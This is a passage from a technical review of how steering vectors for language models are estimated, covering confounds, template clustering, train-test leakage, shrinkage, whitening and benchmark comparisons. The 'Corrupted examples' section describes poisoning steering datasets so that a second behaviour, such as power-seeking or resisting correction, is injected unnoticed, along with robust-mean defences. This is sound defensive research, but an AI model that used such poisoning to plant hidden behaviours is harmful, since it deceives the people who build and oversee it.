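As pairs are added, the vector becomes almost perfectly reproducible, but its alignment with the intended direction never exceeds 0.89. Convergence doesn't show that the vector is the right one, because every sample contains the same bias b. Bias also makes a vector look more stable, since it lengthens δ and so lowers the measured noise-to-signal ratio, here from 25 to 20. The Yoruba sentiment vector that turned out to measure message length was an extreme case of such bias.

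Bias often comes from an attribute that is more common in one class than in the other. If the attribute adds a vector u to the activations, and a share p⁺ of positive texts and p⁻ of negative texts have it, the bias is b = (p⁺ − p⁻)u. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Text Embedding Interpolation for Continuous Image Steering* (2026) gives the example of an age direction from a dataset of mostly old men, which mixes gender with age. If 90 per cent of the old people and half of the young people are men, the bias is 0.4u, where u is the difference in activations between men and women.

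Contrast pairs cancel an attribute that both members share, but not one that differs systematically between them. *AutoLexSteer*, which builds its pairs from lists of clue words, therefore drops any pair whose two lists differ in length by more than two tokens.

### A vector for the answer label

Yuan and Vlachos (2026), in *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models*, describe a vector that seemed to repair a model's logic. They asked Llama 3.2 1B Instruct whether one statement followed from another or contradicted it. The model always answered that it followed, so it missed all 4,957 contradictions. They computed the vector as the mean difference in activations between the cases the model got right and those it got wrong. Because every failure was a contradiction, the vector also contrasted the two answer labels.

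Adding the vector only to questions about contradictions led the model to answer all of them correctly. Adding it to questions where the statement did follow reduced the model's accuracy on them from 99.6 to 40.4 per cent, because it called most of them contradictions.

Two controls make it likely that the vector simply favoured one label. Adding a constant to that label's score produced the same accuracy on three other reasoning tests, and steering only the final label token produced the full effect. The claim that every steering strength causes the damage is less secure. The researchers used a strength of 1.5, but they report perfect accuracy on the whole benchmark at strengths from 0.25 to 1 in their sweep.

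A vector computed from shuffled success and failure labels worked just as well. Yuan and Vlachos attribute this to the confound, but shuffling removes the confound on average, so uneven noise is a likelier explanation. If the difference between the two answers accounts for most of the variance, even a mean difference computed from shuffled labels points roughly along that difference, with either sign. Rescaling the vector to a fixed length then makes it strong enough to flip the answer.

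### A planted topic, and a way to remove it

Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, deliberately introduced a confound. They took ten concepts from AxBench, a steering benchmark, and sorted the instructions into five topics. They built two training sets of equal size, one with the natural mix of topics and one with about 90 per cent of its examples from a single topic.

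Their basic vector is *grand-mean-centred*, meaning it is the average activation for the target concept minus the average of all the class means (the grand mean). They scored the steered text on the same 0-to-2 scale that Yang and colleagues used.

| Vector | Score, natural topics | Score, skewed topics | Cosine with topic, skewed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grand-mean-centred | 0.565 | 0.306 | 0.849 |
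| Same, with the proposed projection | about 0.62 | 0.543 | 0.071 |
| Same, with the known topic direction removed | – | 0.583 | 0 |

The skew lowered the basic vector's score by 46 per cent. A topic that was equally common in every class would have cancelled out, so the target's examples must have been more skewed than the others. The vector has a cosine of 0.849 with the topic, so its cosine with any direction perpendicular to the topic is at most 0.53. If the concept is perpendicular to the topic, the bias is at least 1.6 times as long as the signal. If a dataset had that much bias and its trace(Σ_D) were 25 times the squared length of τ, bias would exceed noise from about the tenth pair.

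The projection keeps only the directions in which the target class varies more than other classes do. For each class, the method computes a *scatter* matrix, which holds the average squares and products of the activations' coordinates after subtracting the grand mean. It subtracts the other classes' average scatter, multiplied by a weight w that the researcher chooses, from the target's scatter. It then takes the k leading eigenvectors of the result and projects the basic vector onto the space they span.

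A two-dimensional example shows why this works. Suppose the topic shifts each activation by +3 or −3 along one axis, and the target concept shifts it by 2 along the other axis, which also has noise of variance 1. The +3 topic appears in 90 per cent of the target class's examples and in half of the examples in each of many other classes, so the grand mean is close to (0, 0). The basic vector is then (2.4, 2), which has a cosine of 0.77 with the topic axis.

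The average squared value along the topic axis is 9 in every class, whatever the mix of topics. Along the concept axis, it is 5 in the target class and 1 in the others. Subtraction therefore penalises the topic axis far more heavily than the concept axis. With k = 1, the vector's cosine with the topic axis falls to 0.55 at w = 1, 0.22 at w = 3 and 0.06 at w = 10.

The method needs examples labelled for the target concept and several others, but no topic labels. In a separate test, Xenos and colleagues found that five to ten other concepts provided most of the benefit. They chose k and w separately for each concept, which gives the projection an advantage over methods with fewer settings. With k = 32 and w = 1 throughout, the projection still beat every other steering method in 10 of 12 combinations of model and task.

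The formula also implies that the projection can remove a confound only if the other classes vary along it. If every example of the target concept is a bulleted list and no other class contains one, the projection keeps the list format as part of the concept.

### Three hundred pairs from ten templates

The formula trace(Σ_D)/n assumes independent pairs, and pairs from a shared template are not independent. Suppose n pairs come in clusters of m. Let ρ be the average of eᵢ·eⱼ for two different pairs in the same cluster, divided by trace(Σ_D), and suppose that pairs from different clusters are independent. The n squared terms still average trace(Σ_D) each, but the n(m − 1) products within clusters now average ρ × trace(Σ_D) instead of zero. Dividing the total by n² gives

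average of ‖δ̂ − δ‖² = (trace(Σ_D)/n) × (1 + (m − 1)ρ).

This is the error of a smaller number of independent pairs, the *effective sample size*:

**n_eff = n/(1 + (m − 1)ρ).**

With 300 pairs from 10 templates, there are m = 30 pairs per template. If ρ = 0.1, the divisor is 1 + 29 × 0.1 = 3.9, so the 300 pairs are equivalent to about 77 independent pairs. Adding more pairs from the same 10 templates can't raise this above 10/0.1 = 100. With the same ρ, 300 pairs from 100 templates would be equivalent to 250.

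Splitting the pairs into random halves hides the problem because both halves contain pairs from every template and so share the templates' deviations. With ν = 25, the vectors from the two halves would have a cosine of about 0.89, and the split-half formula would give an alignment of 0.97 for the full set. Putting five whole templates in each half lowers the cosine to about 0.61 and the formula's estimate to 0.87, which is the correct value for 77 independent pairs.

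A dataset with only one template cannot be split this way. *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation* (2026) uses 100 subjects in a single template for most of its text concepts, pairing "a chef is happy" with "a chef is sad". If the template affects the difference between the two sentences, it does so in every pair, which creates a bias that no comparison within the dataset can reveal.

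The way data is split into training and test sets can inflate the measured accuracy of classifiers trained on activations. *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026) reports nearly perfect detection even in a control test designed to contain no useful information. Some activations were near-duplicates, and random splitting had put copies in both the training and the test data. In *Learning to Read Out* (2026), 37 per cent of the positive test words had another form of the same word in the training data. Keeping all forms of a word on the same side of the split reduced accuracy to chance for one category, but lowered the median accuracy by only about 0.04.

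Material shared between the training and test sets can also make a result look worse. *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict* (2026) used pairs of nearly identical inputs with opposite labels. When a random split separated the partners, the classifier gave many test inputs their partner's label, and its accuracy was 24 per cent. With a grouped split, which keeps partners together, accuracy was 56 per cent. The choice of split sometimes makes almost no difference. In *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026), random and grouped splits agreed to within 0.003 in AUROC for all five models. Still, there is little reason to rely on a random split, because a grouped one takes almost no extra effort.

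### Corrupted examples

Some pairs in a dataset may simply be wrong. Anderson, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Dataset Corruption in LLM Steering*, deliberately corrupted up to 40 per cent of the 800 training pairs for each of six behaviours, including power-seeking and myopic reward. They tested three chat models with 3 to 7 billion parameters and measured steering by the gap between the model's scores for the two answers. They used three kinds of corruption:

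- random corruption, which replaces texts with strings of random characters;
- mislabelling, which swaps the two members of a pair;
- coordinated corruption, which replaces pairs with pairs for another behaviour.

If a share ε of the pairs is random text, those pairs have an average difference of zero, so the population mean difference falls from δ to (1 − ε)δ. If the same share is swapped pairs, their average difference is −δ and the population mean becomes (1 − 2ε)δ. If it is pairs for another behaviour with direction δ′, the mean becomes (1 − ε)δ + εδ′.

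The table shows the resulting predictions. Those for the coordinated case assume that δ and δ′ have equal lengths and a cosine of −0.67, which Anderson and colleagues measured between the directions for coordinating with other AIs and resisting correction.

| Corrupted share | Push along δ, random | Push along δ, mislabelled | Push along δ, coordinated | Alignment with δ, coordinated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
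| 10% | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.996 |
| 20% | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.98 |
| 30% | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.91 |
| 40% | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.75 |

The experimental results broadly match this arithmetic. Steering changed little until 10 to 20 per cent of the data was corrupt. Beyond that level, random text still had little effect, but mislabelling substantially weakened steering for most behaviours. Both kinds of corruption mainly shortened the vector and hardly changed its direction, so increasing the steering strength could largely repair the damage.

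Coordinated corruption is worse because it changes the vector's direction. It usually also strengthened the injected behaviour, though not always in the two larger models. When the two behaviours had similar directions, the intended behaviour changed little and sometimes improved, so an attacker could add a second behaviour without anyone noticing. Scores on a small general-knowledge test also barely changed.

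Increasing the training set from 800 to 8,068 pairs reduced the variation between runs, but mislabelled and coordinated corruption still did about as much damage. The formula predicts this for bias.

A *robust mean* is designed to limit the influence of bad examples. Lee and Valiant's 2022 estimator computes the ordinary mean, gives less weight to points far from it, and averages again. Anderson and colleagues applied this estimator to each class separately. With up to 30 per cent random text, it steered as well as the mean of the clean examples. It also nearly matched the clean mean when examples were mislabelled, except at 40 per cent, and removed most of the effect of injecting an opposing behaviour. On clean data it did almost no harm.

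The robust method was less reliable when the injected behaviour resembled the intended one. In one case, it wrongly classified the genuine examples as outliers and moved the vector closer to the injected behaviour. Three other robust methods, including a median of block averages, mostly did no better than the ordinary mean, and some of them detected no outliers.

The researchers suspect that the activations are too far from Gaussian and that there are too few pairs for so many dimensions. Distance from the class mean may also be a poor way to identify mislabelled examples. In the running example, each class has a total noise of 50 and δ has length 2. A correctly labelled example typically lies √50, or about 7.1, from the mean of its labelled class, while a mislabelled one typically lies √54, or about 7.3, from that mean.

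### Concepts with several directions

Even in a clean dataset, the mean difference can be misleading if the concept changes activations differently in different contexts. Suppose the pairs fall into K equally common groups whose mean differences are perpendicular and equally long. The overall mean is then shorter than each group's mean by a factor of √K, and its cosine with each of them is 1/√K, or about 0.45 for five groups. Adding pairs only makes the estimate of this overall mean more accurate.

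*MAST* (2026) studies models that answer questions about images, and divides the activations for each of four tasks into five clusters. The average cosine between a cluster's steering vector and the overall mean was 0.65 for counting, 0.58 for spatial relations, 0.42 for distance and 0.36 for depth. If the clusters were the same size and their vectors the same length, the average cosine between two clusters' vectors would be about 0.28 for counting and slightly negative for depth. A single vector would then summarize the counting clusters tolerably but the depth clusters poorly.

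Sampling noise can also produce low cosines. Each cluster contains only part of the data, so its estimated direction has more error than the overall mean, and the two can differ even if every cluster has the same true direction. Braun interprets low directional agreement between single pairs as a sign that different pairs elicit different directions for the same behaviour, but noise alone lowers the agreement to about 0.21 when ν is 25. One can check for separate directions by splitting each cluster in half and estimating a direction from each half. If the clusters have different true directions, cosines should be high between halves of the same cluster and low between clusters.

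Noise around one direction would also normally produce a distribution with a single peak. *Curveball Steering* (2026) computed a separate steering shift for each activation and measured its cosine with the overall mean difference. For willingness to accept correction, the cosines had several peaks, although the nonlinear method used to compute the shifts may have created some of this structure.

Differences between instructions can also split a dataset into groups. *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?* (2026) follows the usual method for persona vectors, with five instruction pairs and 100 questions. For some concepts, one or more instruction pairs produced a different direction from the rest. Averaging only the largest group that agreed gave better results in 67 per cent of comparisons at the same layer and strength. But a pilot test indicated that this was worth doing for only 6 of 60 combinations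 of model and concept, so the ordinary average was usually good enough.

If the groups do differ, more than one vector can be used instead. *Concept Heterogeneity-aware Representation Steering* (2026) models each class as a set of clusters and chooses the shift based on the input. It reports consistently better results than methods that apply the same shift everywhere.

### A different kind of prompt

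Bias also depends on where someone uses the vector. If the concept has direction δ in the training texts and δ_new in the new ones, then b = δ − δ_new, even if the training set has no confound. A possible example is the set of vectors that Hao and colleagues built from multiple-choice questions, which had no obvious effect on the behaviour in new questions.

A model's activations on exam essays are another likely case. *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora* (2026) trains classifiers to judge how well a learner writes in a foreign language. Exams often set a particular topic for each level, so a classifier can learn the topic instead of the writer's ability. A random split cannot reveal this, because essays from the same exam appear in both the training and test sets. The paper therefore also tests each classifier on a collection of essays excluded from its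 training.

Detection can also get worse when the new texts contain less evidence of the concept. *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (Hai and Li, 2026) describes a classifier that perfectly separates sentences such as "He is a doctor" and "She is a doctor". Its AUROC falls to 0.70 on a realistic collection in which about 70 per cent of sentences give no clue to gender.

Even a perfect vector could not do much better, because in 49 per cent of the comparisons behind the AUROC, neither text contains a clue. A detector can only guess in those cases, so its AUROC cannot exceed 1 − 0.49/2, or about 0.76. This limit comes from the texts, not from bias or sampling noise in the vector, so only texts that contain more evidence can raise it.

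Some directions do transfer. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* trained classifiers to detect four types of error in a model's reasoning and tested them on a fifth. The AUROC stayed above 0.91 whichever type was held out.

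## Can another estimator manage with fewer pairs?

If the noise is Gaussian and nothing is known about δ, no estimator has a smaller worst-case squared error than the plain average. So another estimator can manage with fewer pairs only if it uses a correct assumption about δ or data beyond the pairs.

### Shrinking the whole vector

In 1961, James and Stein published an estimator whose expected squared error is smaller than the plain average's for every δ, provided that the noise is Gaussian and equally strong in at least three dimensions. It multiplies the estimate by a number below 1. Srinath and Venkataramanan (2016), in *Cluster-Seeking James-Stein Estimators*, give the formula for a single noisy vector, and *Topics in Probability, Parametric Estimation and Stochastic Calculus* (2025) gives it for an average of n observations. In the notation used here, the multiplier is

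1 − ((d − 2)/d) × trace(Σ_D)/(n‖δ̂‖²),

which is about 1/(1 + ν/n) when d is large. In the running example with even noise and 100 pairs, the multiplier is 0.8 and the expected squared error falls from 1 to 0.8. With ten pairs, the multiplier is 0.29 and the error falls from 10 to 2.9. The worst-case bound still holds, because the improvement vanishes as δ grows longer.

Shrinkage leaves the alignment at 0.89 with 100 pairs and 0.53 with ten, because multiplying a vector by a positive number doesn't change its direction. It therefore doesn't help anyone who rescales the vector or tunes its strength afterward. At a fixed strength, shrinkage weakens the average push along δ to 80 per cent of its original size with 100 pairs and 29 per cent with ten. If the signal is very weak, the multiplier can become negative and reverse the vector, so the usual version replaces negative values with zero.

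Uneven noise can remove even the gain in squared error. Repeating the proof with a general covariance matrix shows that a multiplier of this form can improve on the average for every δ only if the effective rank exceeds 2. In the spiked example the effective rank is exactly 2, so no such multiplier can improve on the average for every δ.

Shrinking the estimate δ̂ towards something other than zero changes its direction. Srinath and Venkataramanan explain that one can keep the part of the estimate inside a chosen subspace and shrink only the rest. Suppose a researcher already has a vector u for a related concept, and its cosine with δ is 0.8. Under even noise, keeping the part of δ̂ along u and shrinking the rest raises the alignment from 0.53 to 0.83 with ten pairs, and from 0.89 to 0.92 with 100. With ten pairs, nearly all of the gain comes from u, which has an alignment of 0.80 by itself.

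### Shrinking some directions more than others

Let sᵢ be the squared component of δ that we expect along the i-th eigenvector of Σ_D. If we multiply that coordinate of δ̂ by w, its expected squared error is

(1 − w)²sᵢ + w²λᵢ/n.

The first term is lost signal and the second is remaining noise. Their sum is smallest at

**wᵢ = sᵢ/(sᵢ + λᵢ/n).**

The vector turns only if these weights differ, which requires the ratio of expected signal to noise to vary between directions.

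In the spiked example with 100 pairs, suppose we expect δ to be spread evenly over all 4,096 directions. The estimator then gives the dominant direction a weight of 0.002 and each of the others a weight of 0.89, so it practically drops the dominant one. If δ has no component in that direction, this halves the expected squared error and raises the alignment from about 0.89 to 0.94. The plain average would need 200 pairs to match it.

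If δ lies entirely along the dominant direction, dropping that direction leaves only noise. By the simple alignment formula, dropping it worsens the estimate once its cosine with δ exceeds about 0.30. With 1,000 pairs this threshold falls to 0.11, because there is less noise to remove. The pairs give a quite accurate estimate of the dominant direction but a noisy estimate of how much of δ lies along it. Directions for other concepts at the same layer could supply typical values of sᵢ, as long as the new concept resembles them. The projection of Xenos and colleagues also treats directions unequally, using other labelled concepts to choose which to keep.

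### Whitening aims at a different direction

*Whitening* divides each coordinate by the amount of noise in it. Applied to the mean difference, it gives the direction of *linear discriminant analysis* (LDA):

w = Σ⁻¹δ,

where Σ is the covariance within a class. If both classes are Gaussian with this covariance, no other direction classifies new texts better.

Suppose the noise within each class has variance 9 along one axis and 1 along the other, and the mean difference is δ = (2, 2). The discriminant direction is then proportional to (1, 9), which is 39 degrees from δ. It classifies 85 per cent of new texts correctly, while δ classifies 74 per cent correctly. More examples would not reduce the 39-degree angle, because it is not due to estimation error. *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) proves that the two directions coincide only if δ is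 an eigenvector of the within-class covariance matrix. In the three models that Sadeghi and Becker tested, the best directions for detection had cosines of only about 0.25 to 0.46 with the mean difference.

A covariance matrix in 4,096 dimensions contains about 8.4 million distinct numbers, and one estimated from a few hundred examples has no inverse. Researchers therefore add a constant, called a *ridge*, to every eigenvalue before inverting. Up to an overall factor, each coordinate then has the weight

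ridge/(ridge + λᵢ).

This matches the shrinkage weight above if the expected signal is the same in every direction and the ridge is n/ν times the average variance per dimension. With 100 pairs and ν = 25, the ridge is four times that average. A ridge used to reduce sampling error should grow with n, so that the estimate approaches the mean difference, but one used for classification should shrink as the covariance estimate improves.

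A ridge that works well in one model can work poorly in another. Sadeghi and Becker found an average variance per dimension of about 0.01 in Llama and 4,000 to 7,000 in Gemma, so a ridge of 0.01 would have a large effect in Llama and almost none in Gemma.

*Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (2026) compares ways of inverting the matrix for a detector of harmful prompts. With scarce data, the detector's F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall, here out of 100) was 52.1 without regularisation, 78.3 with a diagonal matrix and 81.7 with a fixed ridge. It was 79.6 with *Ledoit–Wolf shrinkage*, which uses the data to choose how far to move the matrix towards equal variances. The paper recommends Ledoit–Wolf for small samples, although the fixed ridge scored higher in this test.

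### What unlabelled text can supply

Estimating a covariance matrix takes many activations, but they do not necessarily need labels. If the activations are Gaussian and δ is known, using a matrix estimated from N activations in d dimensions retains on average about 1 − d/N of the best squared separation between the classes. In 4,096 dimensions, this is half with 8,200 activations and 90 per cent with 41,000. Running a model on that much unlabelled text takes little compute.

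Unlabelled text supplies the pooled covariance Σ_pool, which includes the signal as well as the noise. If a share π of the texts shows the concept, the signal adds π(1 − π)δδᵀ to the noise covariance Σ. Sadeghi and Becker show that multiplying Σ⁻¹δ by Σ_pool gives a multiple of δ, so Σ_pool⁻¹δ and Σ⁻¹δ point in the same direction as long as δ is exact.

With an estimated δ̂ the equivalence fails badly, because the pooled covariance counts the signal as noise, so whitening with it shrinks the signal but leaves most of the estimation error. In the running example with even noise, a total noise of 50 in each class and 100 separately sampled texts per class, whitening δ̂ with the exact pooled covariance of a balanced mixture shrinks the signal about 83 times as much as the error. The alignment drops from 0.89 to 0.02, and accuracy on new texts from almost perfect to about 59 per cent. Even if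 only 1 per cent of the unlabelled texts show the concept, the alignment drops to 0.43.

*Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty* (2026) uses a pooled covariance of this kind to compare directions. It pools 300 harmful and 300 ordinary prompts, so its whitening gives less weight to the difference between those two groups.

Text that lacks the concept is safer, because it gives the covariance of one class without the signal. It must also match the labelled examples in format and token position, or its noise may differ. Because it contains no pairs, it can't be used to estimate Σ_D, which the shrinkage weights need.

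Using many negative examples also makes the negative class mean more accurate. With separate samples and equal noise in both classes, unlimited negatives halve ν. If ν starts at 25, this raises the alignment from 0.53 to 0.67 with ten positives and from 0.89 to 0.94 with 100. Good pairing can help more. In the earlier example, it cut the total noise from 500 to 100, whereas unlimited negatives would cut it only to 250.

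Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, found a similar pattern with trained detectors. They compared balanced training sets with sets that had 1,750 negatives for detecting spam in Gemma 2 9B and 340 for detecting dishonest answers in Llama 3.3 70B. With one to ten positives, the extra negatives raised the average AUROC of the five best detectors by 0.045 for spam and 0.055 for dishonesty. With 50 to 150 positives, the gains were 0.000 and 0.007. They did not test the mean difference or LDA.

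They also asked a language model to write more spam from the few real examples. Doubling the spam examples this way helped about as much as doubling the number of real ones, but multiplying them by ten or twenty made the detectors worse. Some of the generated messages were very similar, so they added little independent information.

### A thousand points in 4,096 dimensions

Suppose we randomly label 1,000 activations in 4,096 dimensions. A vector w separates the labels if it gives a score of 1 to every activation with one label and −1 to every activation with the other. Finding w means solving 1,000 linear equations in 4,096 unknowns, which is possible whenever the activations are linearly independent, as they generally are. All activations with the same label then project to the same point on w, although the labels are meaningless. Even with about 8,200 activations, around half of all possible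 labellings can be separated perfectly.

Braun fitted a linear discriminant and a logistic regression to 500 positive and 500 negative activations from each dataset, then plotted the same activations along the fitted directions. The two classes separate cleanly in the discriminant plots, but a discriminant fitted to these activations would separate them under almost any labelling. The plots alone are therefore no evidence that the model represents the behaviour along a single direction, though clean separation of new activations would be.

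The plain mean difference also separates its own training examples too well, because each example shifts the vector towards itself. If both classes are drawn from the same Gaussian distribution, with n examples per class, the gap between their training means along δ̂ is about √(2PR/n) standard deviations, where PR is the participation ratio of the within-class noise. With 500 examples per class, training accuracy would be 98 per cent when PR is 4,096 and 62 per cent when PR is 100. Accuracy on new texts would be 50 per cent in both cases.

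### Comparisons on real models

*AxBench* (2025), the paper that introduced the steering benchmark, directly compares estimators on a small sample. It uses 144 labelled examples for each of 500 concepts and averages results over two layers of Gemma 2 2B and two of Gemma 2 9B. Steering scores range from 0 to 2.

| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering score |
|---|---|---|
| Mean difference | 0.942 | 0.239 |
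| Trained linear classifier | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| ReFT-r1 (direction trained for both tasks) | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Sparse autoencoder, feature chosen with labels | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| First component of differences between random examples | 0.712 | 0.127 |
| Sparse autoencoder, feature matched by description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| First component of positive examples | 0.652 | 0.105 |

Principal components give weak results because noise can determine the first component. After subtracting the mean of the positive examples, the first component reflects only the noise within that class, so it need not point along δ. Differences between random examples do contain δ, but only as one source of variance. If δ is perpendicular to the noisiest direction, the first component points along δ only when a quarter of δ's squared length, plus the noise variance along δ, exceeds the within-class variance in the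 noisiest direction. In the spiked example, a quarter of the squared length is only 1, while the variance in the noisiest direction is 25.

ReFT-r1 can steer better than the mean difference with the same examples. It uses more information from them because it adjusts its direction by gradient descent to make the model assign more probability to text with the concept. This optimizes the direction's effect on the output, so better steering doesn't mean that ReFT-r1 estimates δ more accurately.

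Im and Li compared four methods on seven behaviours in Llama 2 7B Chat. Averaged across the behaviours, accuracy on multiple-choice questions was 75 per cent for the mean difference, 57 per cent for a trained classifier's direction, and 53 per cent for each of two principal-component methods. The classifier's vector pointed in a similar direction to the mean difference but was much shorter, and Im and Li tried multipliers only up to 3, so weaker steering may explain part of its lower accuracy. On open-ended questions, the classifier's vector had a larger effect than the mean difference for three of the seven behaviours.

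For detection, covariance adjustment can help even with fewer examples than dimensions. *Geometric Evolution Maps* (2026) trained LDA on 400 examples in 2,048 to 2,560 dimensions and tested it on new ones. Its AUROC exceeded the mean difference's by a median of only 0.008 over 102 comparisons, but by 0.117 in the 22 hardest, which mostly involved deception, threat severity, causation and authorisation. LDA is worth trying for detecting such concepts, although its advantage may come from estimating a different direction that is better for detection, rather than from estimating δ more accurately.

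The evidence for steering is less consistent. Sadeghi and Becker found that a mild covariance adjustment, with a ridge many times the average variance, steered sentiment 27 to 56 per cent more strongly than the mean difference at the same level of side effects. When they estimated the directions from the same kind of text they steered, the gain disappeared in Llama and Gemma and fell to 31 per cent in Qwen. For truthfulness, no direction gained as much as 10 per cent in their main test.

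*HalluTracer* (2026) combines truthfulness scores from a model's layers, either with a plain average or with weights from an estimated covariance matrix. As the training data shrank, the weighted version performed worse relative to the plain average in all 18 conditions. These matrices describe scores from different layers and are far smaller than a covariance matrix of activations, so a small sample can hurt a covariance adjustment even without thousands of dimensions.

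Assuming that only a few variables carry the signal can help if the assumption is true, as in Fan and Fan's gene-expression simulation. A whole concept is rarely held in a few activation coordinates, but it may need only a few entries in a sparse autoencoder's dictionary. Training the dictionary takes a lot of unlabelled text, but labels are then needed only to choose an entry. *Denoising Concept Vectors with Sparse Autoencoders for Improved Language Model Steering* (2025) replaces each activation with its autoencoder reconstruction before taking the mean difference.

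In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) argue that *AxBench* underrated these dictionaries. They matched features to the tags on Stack Exchange posts, and the selected features steered almost as well as LoRA fine-tuning. However, they required at least 50 posts per tag, kept only the 50 best matches and tuned the strength of each feature separately. The result therefore favours concepts for which the dictionary already has a good feature, and a researcher with a new concept may not find one.

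### The case for the plain average

The plain average has no settings to choose, and a researcher can predict its error from the pairs. The variance of a trained direction may also fall as 1/N, as *α-TCAV* (2026) reports for logistic regression. But that variance depends on the regularisation and has no equally simple formula, and a trained direction need not converge to δ.

Tuning also uses up labelled examples. Tyagi and Heimersheim fixed their settings in advance because someone with only a handful of positives can't spare any for validation. With ten held-out texts per class, an AUROC of 0.90 has a standard error of about 0.07, roughly nine times the median gain of 0.008 from LDA in *Geometric Evolution Maps*. Testing both directions on the same texts reduces the error in their difference, but ten texts per class would still rarely be enough to detect a gain that small.
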